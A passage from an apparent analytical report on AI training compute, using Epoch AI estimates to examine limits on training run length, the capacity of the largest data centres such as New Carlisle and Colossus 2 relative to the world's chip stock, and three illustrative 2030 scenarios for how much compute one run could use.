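If the historical trend continues, training time will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The longest runs would then take about seven months in late 2026. If runs are closer to the two months or 100 days given in Epoch AI's other reports, developers have more room to lengthen them than the trend implies. At the 10% to 20% yearly growth that Epoch AI and EPRI expect in their joint analysis, run length would rise from 100 days in 2025 to between five and eight months by 2030.

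When training runs stop getting longer, developers will have to use more chips to stay on trend. Without the 1.4x yearly growth in run length, training compute would grow 2.9x a year instead of 4x. Epoch AI says developers could respond by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several of them. Either would tend to raise the share of AI spending assigned to a single run.

### Can one run use a developer's whole fleet?

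A developer's chips are spread across many places, and only some of them can easily be used together to train one model. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The data are noisy, and its simulations give growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an earlier study by Epoch AI researchers, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025.

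The record has grown quickly, but so has the world's stock. The table below compares the two, assuming that new chips take three months to install. The 2028 stock is calculated from assumed growth of 2.5x to 3x a year.

| Date | Largest data centre | Capacity, in H100e | Share of the world's operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | 2.9% |
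| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 3.4% |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta), planned | 3.7 million | 2.7% to 3.7% |

The largest site therefore holds about 3% of the world's chips, and current construction plans won't change that share much. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has since become the largest, with an expected 1.1 million H100e, and Epoch AI thinks no site will be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Unless developers train across several sites, a single run's share can't rise much above 3% or 4% for now.

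Splitting chips across sites also limits the training fraction. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 40% of Anthropic's chips, and Colossus 2 had about 45% of SpaceXAI's. The largest site OpenAI used, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, had the equivalent of 21% of OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI shares it with Microsoft. None of the three companies could have put 80% of its compute into one run at a single site.

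Training across several campuses would remove this limit. Epoch AI says this is uncommon today, though developers have demonstrated it with models smaller than the largest ones. Power shortages may push developers toward it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, because it is hard to deliver enormous amounts of electricity to one place. Even then, a company like Anthropic, which has chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, would find it hard to use its whole fleet for one training run, because software and networks that suit one kind of chip don't automatically suit another. To use every chip, the company would also have to stop serving customers.

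### Three combinations for 2030

The following combinations are illustrations, not forecasts. The runs include any reinforcement learning.

| | Two dominant developers | Moderate consolidation | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer share | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Training fraction | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Length of the run | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Run share | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| Year share | 10.5% | 2% | 0.25% |

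In the first column, two companies of equal size use 70% of the world's chips, and one of them gives a single model 40% of its compute for as long as is economical. This requires the leaders to keep growing faster than the industry for most of the decade, and inference to become efficient enough to leave that much compute for training. Even then, the run share is well below 26%. Reaching 26% would require one developer to have roughly half of the world's chips and give roughly half of its compute to the run.

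Moderate consolidation fits the current evidence best. A 20% developer share requires only a modest continuation of OpenAI's recent gains, and the other two factors can stay close to what developers can plausibly do now. The year share would still be about four times Grok 4's.

In the third column, the share falls because several companies keep pace with one another, agents and experiments use most of the research budget, and fast progress in algorithms favours short runs. The largest run could still be much bigger than today's because the world would have many more chips.

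The combinations also differ in how hard they are to build. If AI data centres worldwide have 100 GW in 2030 and all chips are equally efficient, the largest run would need 14 GW in the first case, 4 GW in the second and 1 GW in the third. A single campus could supply the second or third, since campuses could have 1 to 5 GW according to Epoch AI's 2024 report. The first would need at least three 5 GW campuses.
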